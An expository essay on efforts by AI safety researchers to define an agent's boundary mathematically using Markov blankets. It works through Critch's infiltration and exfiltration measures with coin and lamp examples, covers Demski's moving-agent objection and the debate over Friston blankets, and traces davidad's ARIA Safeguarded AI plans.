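# Formal definitions of an agent's boundary, and whether Markov blankets supply one

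## What would a definition of an agent's boundary have to do, and why try a Markov blanket?

An agent is something that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a person, a company, or perhaps a computer program. Its boundary is whatever separates its inside from its environment. Most mathematical models of agents, including those in game theory and reinforcement learning, assume this separation and then describe how the agent and the world exchange actions and observations. But real agents are made of the same matter as their surroundings, with no dividing line given in advance. To say precisely that an AI system has manipulated a person, or has left the person alone, we must first say where the person stops. Since 2022, a small group of researchers, most of them concerned with AI safety, has tried to define such boundaries using Markov blankets,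 a tool from statistics.

Chris Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, repeats a list of examples that Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher, uses to explain boundaries. The list includes a cell membrane, a person's skin and a digital firewall. A list of atoms can't define the cell, because water and nutrients cross the membrane all the time, making the list out of date almost at once while the cell carries on. A line in space works better for the skin, though it has to move with the person. It doesn't work for the firewall, because a computer behind the firewall may be in the same room as one outside it. The firewall separates them by controlling which messages get through.

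Another problem with a line is that anyone can draw one around a person's left arm and half a table, so a definition needs a reason to prefer the skin. Critch offers a causal reason, defining a boundary as "the approximate causal separation of regions", where the regions may lie in physical space or in an abstract one such as a computer network. The skin, unlike the line around the arm and half the table, qualifies because most of what affects a person's inside does so through the skin and the senses.

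### The statistical ideas

Lakin's plain-language account, *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, gives an example that will illustrate most of the concepts: light reaches an eye, and the eye sends a signal to a brain. To make this exact, suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability. The eye's signal matches the lamp's state nine times in ten, and the brain registers that signal correctly nine times in ten. Lamp, eye and brain are three random variables, quantities with uncertain values but definite probabilities. A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows show which variables each one directly depends on. The Bayes net for this example is lamp → eye → brain.

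The states of the lamp and the brain match 82 per cent of the time. Both links work in 81 per cent of cases, and in another 1 per cent both fail and the errors cancel. The state of the brain is therefore evidence about the lamp. But if the eye is reporting light, the brain registers light with probability 0.9 whether the lamp is on or off, because the lamp can affect the brain only through the eye. The lamp and the brain are therefore conditionally independent given the eye.

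Conditional mutual information turns this yes-or-no property into a quantity. It is the number of bits that one variable tells about another when a third is already known, a bit being what one learns from the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For variables X and Y, given Z, the formula is

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) · log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) · p(y | z) ) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. The fraction compares how often x and y occur together, given z, with how often they would do so if they were independent given z. If the two always match, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and so is the whole sum. In the example the brain tells about 0.32 bits about the lamp to someone who knows nothing of the eye, and 0 bits to someone who knows the eye's state. Suppose next that a surgeon implants an electrode that copies the lamp's state straight into the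 brain. The brain now tells 0.47 bits about the lamp even to someone who knows what the eye reported. Those 0.47 bits measure a leak around the eye.

A Markov blanket of a variable, or of a group of variables, is a set of other variables that, once known, make it independent of everything else. Without the electrode, the eye is a Markov blanket for the brain. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayes nets, introduced the term in 1988 and showed that a variable's blanket can be built from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), its children (the nodes its own arrows point to) and its children's other parents. The other parents matter if, for example, a finger sometimes presses on the eye and makes it signal light. If the eye signals light while the lamp is off, the finger is probably the cause. Knowing the eye's state therefore links the lamp and the finger, which were otherwise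 independent, so the lamp's blanket has to include both the eye and the finger.

Agents also last through time, so we need the concept of a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. In a dice game, for example, a piece's next square depends on its present square and the roll, whatever path it took to get there. Lakin runs three chains side by side, for a person, the person's boundary and the environment, and lets the person and the environment influence each other only through the boundary. The model therefore has no arrow straight from the environment to the person (infiltration) or straight from the person to the environment (exfiltration, of which mind-reading would be a case). In reality both exist to some degree, since viruses get in without permission and brain waves leak out. A real blanket is therefore approximate, and conditional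 mutual information is the natural measure of how approximate it is.

Markov blankets are appealing for the three cases because they need not be surfaces in space, so they can suit a firewall as well as a skin. They also allow for degrees, and we can check for one without knowing what the agent wants.

### From Pearl to Critch

Pearl used Markov blankets mainly to identify which variables a calculation could ignore. In active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of living systems, a blanket instead surrounds an organism's internal states. It consists of sensory states, through which the environment influences the organism, and active states, through which the organism influences the environment. Researchers dispute whether such a blanket belongs to the organism or only to a scientist's model of it.

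Critch came to the idea in 2022 from game theory. Critch's *«Boundaries» Sequence*, four posts published between July and December of that year, aimed to trace a path from a missing concept in the foundations of game theory to gaps in AI alignment, and then to the risk of human extinction. Critch found Friston's writing unclear about what counts as a decision or an action, and rebuilt the mathematics from Pearl's causal graphs, without Friston's assumption that a living system minimises a quantity called free energy. The resulting diagram was nearly identical to one in a 2022 textbook that Friston co-wrote. The match encouraged Critch, but it is weak evidence that the division is right, because both lines of work start from Pearl's work, and Friston's ideas were already in wide circulation.

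### Lakin's compilation and the people in it

Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (May 2023) gathers the scattered work into an annotated list of posts. The people in it came to the subject for different reasons. Mark Miller, a computer scientist, works on object-capability security, in which a process can read or change a resource only if it holds the permission to do so. In Lakin's reading, an agent has something similar, because only you can observe your experience, which resembles a read permission, and only you can control your actions, which resembles a write permission. John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agency, mostly contributed questions, including why biological systems are so modular, whether boundaries appear by default in complex systems or only under selection, and what it takes, thermodynamically, to maintain one.

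Lakin prefers the word "membrane" because readers kept taking "boundary" in its everyday sense of a rule that people set about how others may treat them. Critch had warned against the same confusion. A fence or a national border may exist because of social rules, but the boundary is the separation itself.

Critch's interest began with bargaining. Theories of bargaining need a disagreement point, the result that each side falls back on if the talks fail. Utility functions do not supply one, because the standard axioms do not fix their zero point or scale. The fallback can also change, because one side can threaten the other's unless something protects it, as a home protects a person who walks away from a deal. Critch then moved to a much broader thesis, quoted in Lakin's compilation, that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences and probably "better able to carve reality at the joints".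 An outsider can in principle detect a boundary by counting bits of information between variables, but can see preferences only indirectly, through behaviour. This contrast seems too sharp. One reader replied that a program with its source code on display has perfectly visible preferences. Detecting a boundary by counting bits also requires choosing the variables first.

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, wants something narrower. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, he says the goal is to formalise prohibitions on doing harm, on disrespecting autonomy and, at the most ambitious, on excluding humans from cooperation. Such prohibitions are appealing because they need very little ethics. davidad accepts that they also leave much out, since a ban on crossing people's boundaries could cover death by violence or pandemic but not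 death by cancer, which happens inside the blanket. Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* takes a similar position. It treats an agent as safe, for the most part, if its membrane stays intact, a bare minimum that doesn't guarantee the agent anything good in the outside world.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, wants something more abstract. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent by the choices open to it, including those it does not take, so counterfactuals are central. In Lakin's summary, Garrabrant cares about boundaries as things that keep causes local and the world predictable, which is different from caring about the boundaries of agents in particular. Garrabrant also wants to remove the single global clock that Critch's formalism uses. Davidad agrees that the clock is inadequate, but thinks a partial order (a record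 of which events precede which, with some pairs left unordered) may be enough for safety.

### What became of davidad's plan

Davidad's version came closest to a practical trial. In December 2022 davidad proposed the Open Agency Architecture, a scheme for checking the plans of very capable AI against formal safety criteria. It rests on the hypothesis that there is a set of features, intelligible to humans, that would make catastrophe unlikely if an AI kept them all within limits. Davidad was optimistic about finding such a set largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's progress on boundaries. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, then made davidad director of its Safeguarded AI programme. In early 2024 Lakin presented the work on boundaries as part of that larger plan.

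The published plans specify safety differently. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) specifies it as an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The people who model each application define "injured". Dalrymple does not mention Markov blankets or agents' boundaries and gives no reason for leaving them out.

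The programme has since changed course for unrelated reasons. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so training specialised ones was no longer worth the money. As of 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million, Nora Ammann directs it and davidad is a technical advisor. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million into tools that AI agents can use to write formally verified software, starting with cybersecurity, and says the programme will close at the end of 2027. It does not cover agents' boundaries either. The most closely related theory grant went to a project by Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda Lakin had listed for its work on detecting agents, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page marks that project as closed.

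A formally verified firewall was davidad's leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025, and firewalls were on Critch's list of boundaries from the start. For people and cells, most of the problem is discovering where the boundary is, but nobody has to discover a firewall's boundary because engineers decide where it goes.

### Five tests

The aims of these researchers yield five tests for a definition. The first is that it should separate inside from outside nontrivially. One critic of Lakin's proposal pointed out that an agent could call its entire state a membrane. Nothing could then harm the agent without piercing the membrane, but every ordinary interaction would pierce it too.

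A definition of an agent's boundary should distinguish action from perception, because a theory of autonomy has to distinguish a person pushing a cup from a person being burned by one. Pearl's Markov blanket does not do this alone, because conditional mutual information is symmetric. Given the state of the eye, the states of the lamp and the brain carry exactly the same amount of information about each other.

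The boundary should stay with an agent that moves or changes. People walk around, and cells take in new matter and divide. A definition that specifies the boundary by particular places or atoms will therefore stop matching the agent.

The definition should also let someone find the boundary in data without knowing beforehand where the agent is. Critch's claim that boundaries are more objective than preferences depends on this, and so does davidad's hope of using boundaries to check AI systems whose concepts are alien to us and keep shifting. For finding them, Lakin suggests causal discovery, a family of methods that infer causal graphs from observations and experiments. Lakin asked a researcher in that field whether it could find agents in the real world, and the researcher's answer amounted to "yeah possibly".

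Finally, a definition has to tell harmful crossings from harmless ones, and intuitions about this are the least settled. A surgeon's knife goes through the skin with the patient's consent, and davidad concedes that without some protocol for consent an overzealous guardian would stop the operation. In the comments on Lakin's post on formalising safety, a reader asked davidad about a series of cases. davidad answered that an act pierces a boundary if it makes the abstract model of that boundary predict worse than it otherwise would. Ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary by this criterion, even when it distracts. Enclosing someone's house in concrete with the person inside probably does, because people can normally walk out into the street. Destroying all of a person's food almost surely does not, so davidad would add separate requirements for things like clean water and sustenance. davidad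 called manipulative advertising a weak point of the whole concept, since its usual forms are already bad and a model of normal human life predicts them well. Another participant raised the case of a virus that a cell lets in through its own gates, as it lets in nutrients, and could not say how the two differ without mentioning the cell's preferences.

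## How does Critch's definition work, and what does it measure?

Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) defines a living system rather than an agent, because many living things are not very agentic. A living system is (a) a part of the world with (b) a boundary that forms an approximate causal separation between its interior, which Critch calls the viscera, and everything outside. The boundary (c) divides into features that carry influence outward and features that carry it inward, and (d) the boundary and viscera together implement a decision-making process that maintains all four properties. Critch calls such a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket", where "directed" refers to the separate outward and inward channels.

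### Four parts and four missing arrows

Critch's definition starts with a world state, which is a complete description of everything at one moment. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state given the present one, so the world's history is a Markov chain. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but doubts that this makes the concept useless.

Each world state splits into the viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. For a person reading at a desk, V would include the state of the brain, A the movements of the hands, P the light falling on the retinas, and E the book, the lamp and everything else. Critch requires the split to be a bijection, meaning that every world state corresponds to exactly one combination of the four values and every combination to exactly one world state.

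A feature of the boundary belongs to A if the viscera mostly controls it, and to P if the environment does. In a comment on the post, Garrabrant doubted that this is a natural division, because both sides or neither will seem to control some features. (The pressure on your palm during a handshake depends on both people's grip.) In reply, Critch proposed using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to assign each feature to whichever side controls more of it. Garrabrant accepted that this produces a division, but still found it too approximate.

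Of the sixteen possible arrows from V, A, P and E to V′, A′, P′ and E′, where a prime marks the next time step, four must be missing. The environment may not act directly on the viscera (E → V′) or on the actions (E → A′), and the viscera may not act directly on the environment (V → E′) or on the perceptions (V → P′). The other twelve are allowed. The lamp can therefore affect the retina in one step and, through the retina, the brain in the next, but it cannot affect the brain in a single step.

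Two quantities measure how far a real system falls short of this. Mut is Critch's notation for conditional mutual information, and Agg is a way of combining the results for all time steps, such as taking their average or maximum.

Infiltration = Agg over time of Mut( (V′, A′) ; E | V, A, P )

Exfiltration = Agg over time of Mut( (P′, E′) ; V | A, P, E )

Infiltration is the number of bits that the present environment adds about the system's next interior state and next actions, for someone who already knows V, A and P. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction. Critch leaves open the choice of Agg, which can greatly change the result. If one bit leaks in at a single step out of a million, the maximum is 1 bit and the average is a millionth of a bit. An average over a lifetime would therefore give almost no weight to a brief breach such as a stabbing.

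### A coin-tossing example

A system of four bits illustrates the formulas. At each step E is a fresh toss of a fair coin. The passive boundary copies the coin (P′ = E), the viscera copies the passive boundary (V′ = P) and the active boundary copies the viscera (A′ = V). A leak is a probability q that the viscera copies the coin directly instead of copying P.

When q = 0, knowing P is enough to predict V′, so infiltration is 0 bits. When q = 1, V′ is the coin and P doesn't help predict it, so infiltration is 1 bit. When q = 0.1, V′ differs from P one time in twenty, because the leak happens one time in ten and the coin then differs from P half the time. Someone who knows P can infer the coin with certainty when V′ differs from P but learns almost nothing about it when they match, so infiltration averages about 0.052 bits. The general formula is h(q/2) − ½h(q), where h(x) is the uncertainty,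 in bits, about an event of probability x.

Exfiltration is 0 for any q, because P′ is a toss that the observer already knows and E′ is a new toss. This zero is trivial, since nothing the system does affects the coin. Suppose instead that q = 0 and the environment's next state copies part of the system. If it copies A, exfiltration is still 0, because the influence goes out through the actions. If it copies V, exfiltration is 1 bit.

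Infiltration measures only the influence that bypasses the passive boundary. Influence that passes through the boundary doesn't affect the score, so a system with low infiltration isn't necessarily independent of its environment. With q = 0, for example, the coin determines everything the system does, after a delay.

The delay also depends on the length of a time step. If someone observes the leak-free system only at every second step, the coin reaches the viscera through P within one interval, and infiltration rises from 0 bits to 1. Critch leaves the length of a time step to future work and doesn't think it crucial, but here it determines whether the system has a perfect boundary or none. For a person, the step would have to be shorter than the time a signal takes to get from the eye to the brain, while for a company it could be much longer.

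### The decision rule

Part (d) of the definition uses a decision rule r, which takes the present V, A and P, but not E, and gives probabilities for V′ and A′. For example, the rule might update some beliefs on the latest perception, store them in the viscera, and then pick at random among the actions that come close to maximising expected utility. Critch also allows rules that settle for a good enough result.

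The description error measures how badly r predicts what the system does. Critch suggests using either the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits of surprise from using the wrong probabilities, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to shift the predicted probabilities to get the true ones. Either will do, provided the error is zero exactly when r matches the true probabilities.

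Zero error therefore implies zero infiltration. If r predicts perfectly, the true probabilities of V′ and A′ are the same for every value of E, because r doesn't use E. So E carries no information about them beyond what V, A and P already carry. For the first of Critch's two measures, the smallest error any rule can achieve equals the infiltration, if both use the same averages. In the coin example with q = 0.1, the best rule gives a 95 per cent probability that V′ will match P, and its error is again 0.052 bits.

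Any boundary without inward leaks therefore has some perfect rule, so part (d) can add to part (b) only by considering behavior over time. Critch holds a single rule fixed and combines its errors over an interval. A small total means that the rule fits well, which requires that infiltration stayed fairly low and that the system did nothing to make the rule a poor description of its later behavior. For example, a bacterium that swims into bleach soon stops behaving like a bacterium, and the rule that described it fails. The condition is deliberately circular, since the rule describes a system whose own choices keep the rule true.

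The surroundings have a corresponding rule, called a situation rule, which predicts P′ and E′ from A, P and E. It works well if exfiltration is low and the environment stays hospitable. Critch suggests that this could define what it means for a living system to have a niche.

Critch stresses that a low description error shows only that the rule predicts the system well. Nothing in the definition measures how well the system decides.

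### Putting the whole world inside

Nothing so far prevents someone from drawing the boundary much too wide. In the coin example with q = 1, infiltration is one bit. If we count the coin as part of the viscera, nothing is left outside. E then has only one possible value, so it carries no information and infiltration is 0. The same move works in any world, so a search for the lowest possible infiltration could always end with the whole universe as a single living system.

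The decision-rule condition does little to stop this, because the laws of physics can serve as the rule. They describe the universe perfectly, and nothing the universe does makes them fail. Part (c) is more of an obstacle, because with nothing outside there is no influence for A and P to carry. But leaving one lamp outside is enough to satisfy it. The rest of the world can then influence the lamp by switching it on and be influenced by its light, and the boundary is about as tight as before.

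A stone also passes, with the rule that it stays as it is. Part (d) excludes things that don't last, such as a sandcastle in a rising tide. It would exclude more if Critch restricted the permitted rules, for example to short ones, since a short rule probably describes a bacterium better than it describes the bacterium and half its pond. But Critch specifies only the rule's inputs and outputs, and treats the rest as not crucial for the post.

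Gunnar Zarncke ran into a smaller version of this problem in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), with a program that looks for agents in unlabelled data from a simulation. The program groups variables that share a lot of information, tests whether each group has a blanket up to some tolerated leak, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. It quickly merged agents that shared resources or interacted in other ways. It also merged solar panels in separate places that all responded to the sunlight in the same way. Zarncke thinks that a real agent's boundary is leaky but lies where the agent can have effective policies linking its inputs to its outputs. If so, finding the agent depends mostly on the decision rule, which is the part that Critch specifies least.

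### Which histories count?

Infiltration also depends on a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. In the coin example, suppose q = 1, so the viscera always copies the coin directly. If the coin is weighted to land heads 99 times in 100, infiltration drops from 1 bit to about 0.08. With a two-headed coin it is 0, even though the viscera still copies the coin directly.

One critic raised this objection after imagining how to apply the definition to Lenia, a simulated world in which stable patterns glide about like simple organisms. A glider seems to have a boundary because it would survive all sorts of encounters, for example by dodging a bullet. If the chosen histories contain only a glider drifting through empty space, many other ways of dividing up that world will score just as well by accident. Adding histories with bullets, food and other patterns would rule out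 most of these alternatives. But one could also add histories with starting conditions so contrived that everything decays into noise, and the definition doesn't specify which histories to include.

The critic proposes starting with the world's stable mechanisms, such as a gun that fires in random directions, and intervening on them to find boundaries. Intervention works in the coin example because setting E to tails by hand changes V at the next step, even if the coin would never have landed tails by itself.

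In Critch's defense, fully detailed histories already contain whatever experiments nature happens to perform, and the real world may have one correct distribution, as the critic concedes. Critch's distribution also follows from the transition function once someone specifies the starting conditions, so it is less arbitrary than "unspecified" suggests. But anyone measuring a boundary has only a sample of data, in which the dangerous events may never have happened. Interventions are also easy to run in simulations and other software, so the objection seems right there. Zarncke calls interventions a promising direction but left them out of the program.

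### Crossing a boundary and violating it

In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin simplifies Critch's account by joining A and P into a single boundary node, B, and leaving out the decision rule. Lakin says a more thorough version would have kept A and P apart. If someone grabs your hand and forces it to sign a contract, the environment has acted directly on your actions, which is infiltration under Critch's formula. It isn't infiltration in Lakin's diagram, because the hand is part of B and the environment is free to act on B.

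Lakin then defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. This is a bigger change, and it conflicts with an example in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Two paramecia (single-celled organisms), Alex and Bailey, open their boundaries to exchange DNA. DNA crosses each boundary, but Critch says there is no violation if Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running and that rule is what opens Bailey's boundary.

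Infiltration is a poor measure of violation. In the coin example, it is higher when the system lets the coin's value in than when an intruder forces it in. If the system opens itself half the time, with V copying the coin directly whenever A = 1, infiltration averages 0.5 bits. If an intruder instead forces the coin's value in at random, also half the time, infiltration is only 0.31 bits, because an observer can't tell which steps were break-ins.

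Critch's criterion is better, but hard to state in his mathematics. The decision rule can't take E as an input, so it will predict badly when DNA arrives directly from outside, whether or not the DNA was invited. If an open pore counts as part of P, however, no infiltration takes place. The post doesn't specify which reading applies, and it defines no quantity for whether a crossing followed the rule.

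Davidad's surgical patient is a harder case than the paramecia because the patient is under anaesthetic during the operation. Measured by infiltration, the surgeon's cut would be a violation. Critch's criterion was that the other party's decision rule should keep operating and decide to open up, but an unconscious patient isn't deciding anything. A decision made before the anaesthetic therefore has to count, and it has to cover removing the tumour but not anything else the surgeon might choose to do.

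Infiltration also misses wrongs that come in through the senses. A commenter on Lakin's distillation raised the general worry, saying that it is not much comfort to know that an attacker can only get at you through the front door. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, a reader's attempt to apply Critch's definition, considers a poker player who pretends to match a bet without putting in all the chips. It suggests that the deception shows up as a higher description error, because the victim didn't expect it. But Critch's error measures how well someone else predicts the victim, not how well the victim predicts events. A deceived player may respond to what they saw exactly as the rule predicts, so both the error and the infiltration can be zero.

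Lakin's *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* (2024) distinguishes injecting someone with harmless saline against their will, which violates a boundary, from injecting a deadly poison, which dissolves it. Stealing from a house and burning it down differ in the same way. Lakin argues that preventing dissolution matters more for keeping agents safe. Critch's mathematics can express dissolution fairly naturally, as an event after which a decision rule permanently stops fitting. Forbidding only dissolution would sensibly allow the surgery, since the patient's rule survives it. But it would also allow the unwanted saline, and a commenter asked whether several such injections a day would eventually amount to dissolution.

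The surgery differs from the saline in that the person consented to it, and "boundary protocols" are supposed to deal with consent. These would be rules for when and how one party may cross another's boundary. Critch speculates that such protocols tend to emerge wherever living systems form colonies, and suspects that there is a theorem to prove. The post's nearest real example is the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethics for research on human subjects, which requires scientists to respect the subjects' autonomy. Critch has also described an electrician who may affect your home only through the repairs you agreed to. The electrician may fix the thermostat but may not make it send emails from your account.

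In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad says that protocols would be strictly better than boundaries alone if they worked, but that he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics. An April 2024 workshop on the mathematics of boundaries got stuck on more basic terms. According to Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), written by a participant, people there were using even "system" and "dynamics" in different senses. The participant used category theory to propose shared definitions of a system, an interface and an interaction, so that a later meeting could debate "boundary" and "boundary violation" instead.

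## Can a Markov blanket follow an agent that moves and changes?

A definition of an agent's boundary should still work when the agent moves. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that a Markov blanket could do this. Lakin summarised his doubt in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, using a grasshopper as an example. Suppose a Bayes net has a node for the contents of each small region of space at each moment, and the grasshopper may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. The net has to represent both hops. A set of nodes that includes either path will contain some empty air, and a set that stops before the hop will miss some of the grasshopper.

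Demski published the full argument in November 2023 and credited it to Sam Eisenstat. It concerns what Wentworth then called structural Markov blankets, which are fixed sets of nodes that cut a given Bayes net in two. Such a blanket can enclose an agent that stays still or moves along a predictable path, but not one whose path depends on a stimulus, which describes almost everything we would call an agent. Waiting to see which way the agent goes doesn't help, because a blanket depends on the model's probabilities. Once every value is known, all the variables are trivially independent, so any set of nodes would qualify as a blanket.

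### Two cells and a lamp

We can quantify the problem using the lamp, eye and brain from the earlier example. Suppose the world has two cells, left and right. The stimulus is a fair coin flip that sends the agent into one cell or the other. A lamp, on or off with equal probability, shines on both cells. Each cell has one node for its surface and one for its middle. In the agent's cell, the surface node is the eye, which matches the lamp nine times in ten, and the middle node is the brain, which matches the eye nine times in ten. In the empty cell, the surface node has the value "nothing" and the middle node is air, which is lit exactly when the lamp is on.

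Suppose the left cell's surface node is the blanket and its middle node is the inside. If the agent goes left, the blanket is perfect and the leak is 0 bits. If the agent goes right, the supposed inside is only air, which carries 1 bit of information about the lamp even when the surface node's state, "nothing", is known. The average leak is half a bit, and it is no lower if the right cell is used instead. Using both cells guarantees that the brain is inside, but a cell of air is always inside too. The leak is then 0.47 bits, because the air matches the lamp's state exactly while the eye detects it with some errors.

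### Variables that move with the agent

Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes one part of the world independent of another, including a variable computed from the original nodes. In the two-cell world, let the eye be the surface node of whichever cell holds the agent, the brain be that cell's middle node, and the air be the other cell's middle node. Given the eye, the brain carries 0 bits about the lamp, the coin and the air, whichever way the coin falls. These derived variables and the agent's location together determine every original node, so no information is lost.

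A commenter pointed out that Critch's definition already lets a boundary follow an agent that moves and changes. Its viscera, boundary and environment are functions of the whole world state, so the atoms they describe can change from one moment to the next.

Demski accepted Wentworth's reply. His post's title now includes "no longer endorsed", and a note explains that he wrongly assumed blankets must relate neatly to a causal model. Lakin removed the grasshopper from the main post on boundaries for the same reason.

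Wentworth then objected that if we don't know where the agent will be, we don't know which function of the variables is the blanket, and if we do know the function, we presumably already know where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because someone can know that skin temperature, the light on the skin and so on add up to a blanket without knowing where the skin is. The two-cell world supports Demski on this, since "whichever cell holds the agent" makes sense before anyone has seen the coin. But it also shows what Wentworth thought was missing, because applying that phrase requires a rule for recognising the agent. Here the rule is that the surface node has a value other than "nothing", and it didn't come from the blanket. Derived variables let a blanket follow an agent that we can already recognise, but that doesn't amount to finding the agent.

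According to Demski, Eisenstat was only somewhat satisfied. Structural blankets come with a causal graph, and Demski guessed that derived variables might lose the causal properties Critch needs to speak of inputs and outputs. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin in London and someone else tosses one in Tokyo, a derived variable can record whether the coins match. That variable is independent of the London result without any blanket between them, because knowing the London result doesn't help anyone guess whether the coins match. Yet turning the London coin over always changes whether they match.

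One commenter suggested recovering the causal meaning through causal abstraction. This means building a high-level causal model from the derived variables and requiring that interventions on the detailed model correspond to interventions on the high-level one, with consistent results. The matching coins fail this requirement, because fixing the Tokyo coin at heads makes each derived variable determine the other without setting either to a particular value. The eye and the brain come closer to meeting it, because covering the agent's eye affects its brain in the same way in either cell. But covering the left cell's surface node is an intervention on the eye only if the agent is in that cell, so the same physical act has to count as a different intervention in the high-level model depending on where the agent is. The commenter didn't work this out, but it looks manageable in simulations, where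 an experimenter can locate the agent before intervening.

### Blankets in models and blankets in the world

Philosophers and cognitive scientists had been arguing about a similar gap in Friston's theory. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings. They accept Pearl blankets but object that people present Friston blankets as if they followed from the same mathematics, when Friston blankets need further assumptions about the world.

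Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles drift in a "primordial soup", pushing and pulling on their neighbours, until they settle into a blob. Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, picked the eight most densely connected ones as the internal states, and traced their parents, children and children's other parents to get the blanket. When coloured in, the result looks like a cell with a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since forces that act only at short range tend to put a particle's blanket next to it. They also object that Friston gave no reason for counting the electrochemical forces and ignoring the Newtonian ones. The blanket also depends on earlier choices, because the number of internal particles had to be decided before the blanket could be identified, and starting from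 a different node gives a different blanket.

The knee-jerk reflex raises more problems for Markov blankets. A doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's cortex can make spinal neurons fire, which makes the leg kick. If the cortical command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is the child's other parent, so the hammer is part of the patient's blanket. If the spinal neurons are the internal state instead, the blanket includes anyone who might move the leg by kicking it.

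Critch's definition handles this case differently, but only if we add a node to the model. In the simple model, both the hammer and the cortex act directly on the spinal neurons. If the neurons belong to the viscera or the active boundary, the hammer's effect is infiltration. If they belong to the passive boundary or the environment, the cortex's effect is exfiltration. Adding a node for the tendon solves the problem, because the hammer then acts on the tendon, which is part of the passive boundary, and the tendon acts on the neurons. The repair is reasonable because the new model is more accurate, but it supports Bruineberg and colleagues' broader point that conditional independence depends on the model. There is always a cause closer to the brain than the one we have called sensory, down to the ions at the last synapse, and a blanket can't determine where we should stop.

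In one of the 35 commentaries published with the article, Thomas Parr, a neuroscientist who has worked with Friston, argued that there is only one kind of blanket but many kinds of model. His example has three beads on a string, joined by two springs. Given the position of the middle bead, the positions of the outer two are independent, so the middle bead is a blanket. It is also a boundary in space, but only because the springs keep the beads apart and in order. Maxwell Ramstead, another of Friston's collaborators, similarly held that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same object in two mathematical settings, one static and one changing over time. That seems right about the mathematics, but it doesn't answer the complaint. If the model determines whether a blanket is a physical boundary, we still need a reason to prefer one model over another.

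Vicente Raja and colleagues thought the article wasn't critical enough. They imagine an animal approaching a gap between two obstacles. We could describe its environment by the position of each obstacle or by the gap itself, and we have to choose before we can look for a blanket. Another commentary took the opposite view, that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions isn't arbitrary.

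This last reply is the most useful one for Critch's purposes. A cell, the person it belongs to and the company that employs the person can all have boundaries at once, and a theory of agents should allow for that. But half a cell has a blanket too, as Bruineberg and colleagues point out, so the theory still needs a reason to count the cell but not the half. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues responded to the commentaries in *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022). They asked again what Friston blankets can explain, and ended by criticising the indiscriminate use of Markov blankets.

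The psychologists Daniel Yon and Philip Corlett propose a third role for blankets, in which an animal builds one in its mind to keep track of what it can and can't control. They suggest testing this by checking whether animals experiment on the world when they are unsure of their influence over it. Such a blanket could be wrong, and they speculate that it may be wrong in psychosis, when patients believe they control things they don't.

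### Boundaries that organisms rebuild

Movement is easier to handle than change, because a moving agent may keep the same parts. Friston had used the cell membrane as the standard example of a blanket and contrasted it with a candle flame, which he said has none because its particles are always changing. The philosopher Kathryn Nave objected that organisms don't keep their parts either, and that cells are much more like flames than like pendulums. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire outer membrane in roughly four to ten minutes, and a cell's enzymes wear out and get replaced long before the cell dies.

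If the nodes of the Bayes net are particular molecules, any blanket around the slime mould disappears within minutes. We could instead use functional parts, such as "the membrane, whatever it is currently made of", as Wentworth does, and this works for the same reason. But Nave asks how we pick out the organism's organisation while its matter keeps changing, and what the blanket adds once we have done so. One answer is that, once we have identified the membrane, the blanket lets us use conditional mutual information to measure how much information bypasses it and whether that amount is growing.

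Nave's deeper objection is harder to answer: a blanket describes how a structure limits what happens inside and outside it, but a living thing's activity also produces that structure. Unlike a pendulum, which is still a pendulum when it stops swinging, an organism is dead once all its activity stops. Critch's definition does require the boundary and viscera to carry out a process that maintains them, but the mathematical condition is only that a decision rule continues to fit, so a stone can meet it.

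### Looking for blankets in data

If we need a rule for recognising agents in addition to Markov blankets, a computer may be able to learn one. Zarncke's program, published in December 2025, is the most direct attempt at this. It uses data from a simulation in which simple controllers share an environment. The program first discards variables that hardly change, then groups the rest and tests the groups for approximate blankets. Once the groups pass, it labels each variable as sensory, active, internal or external.

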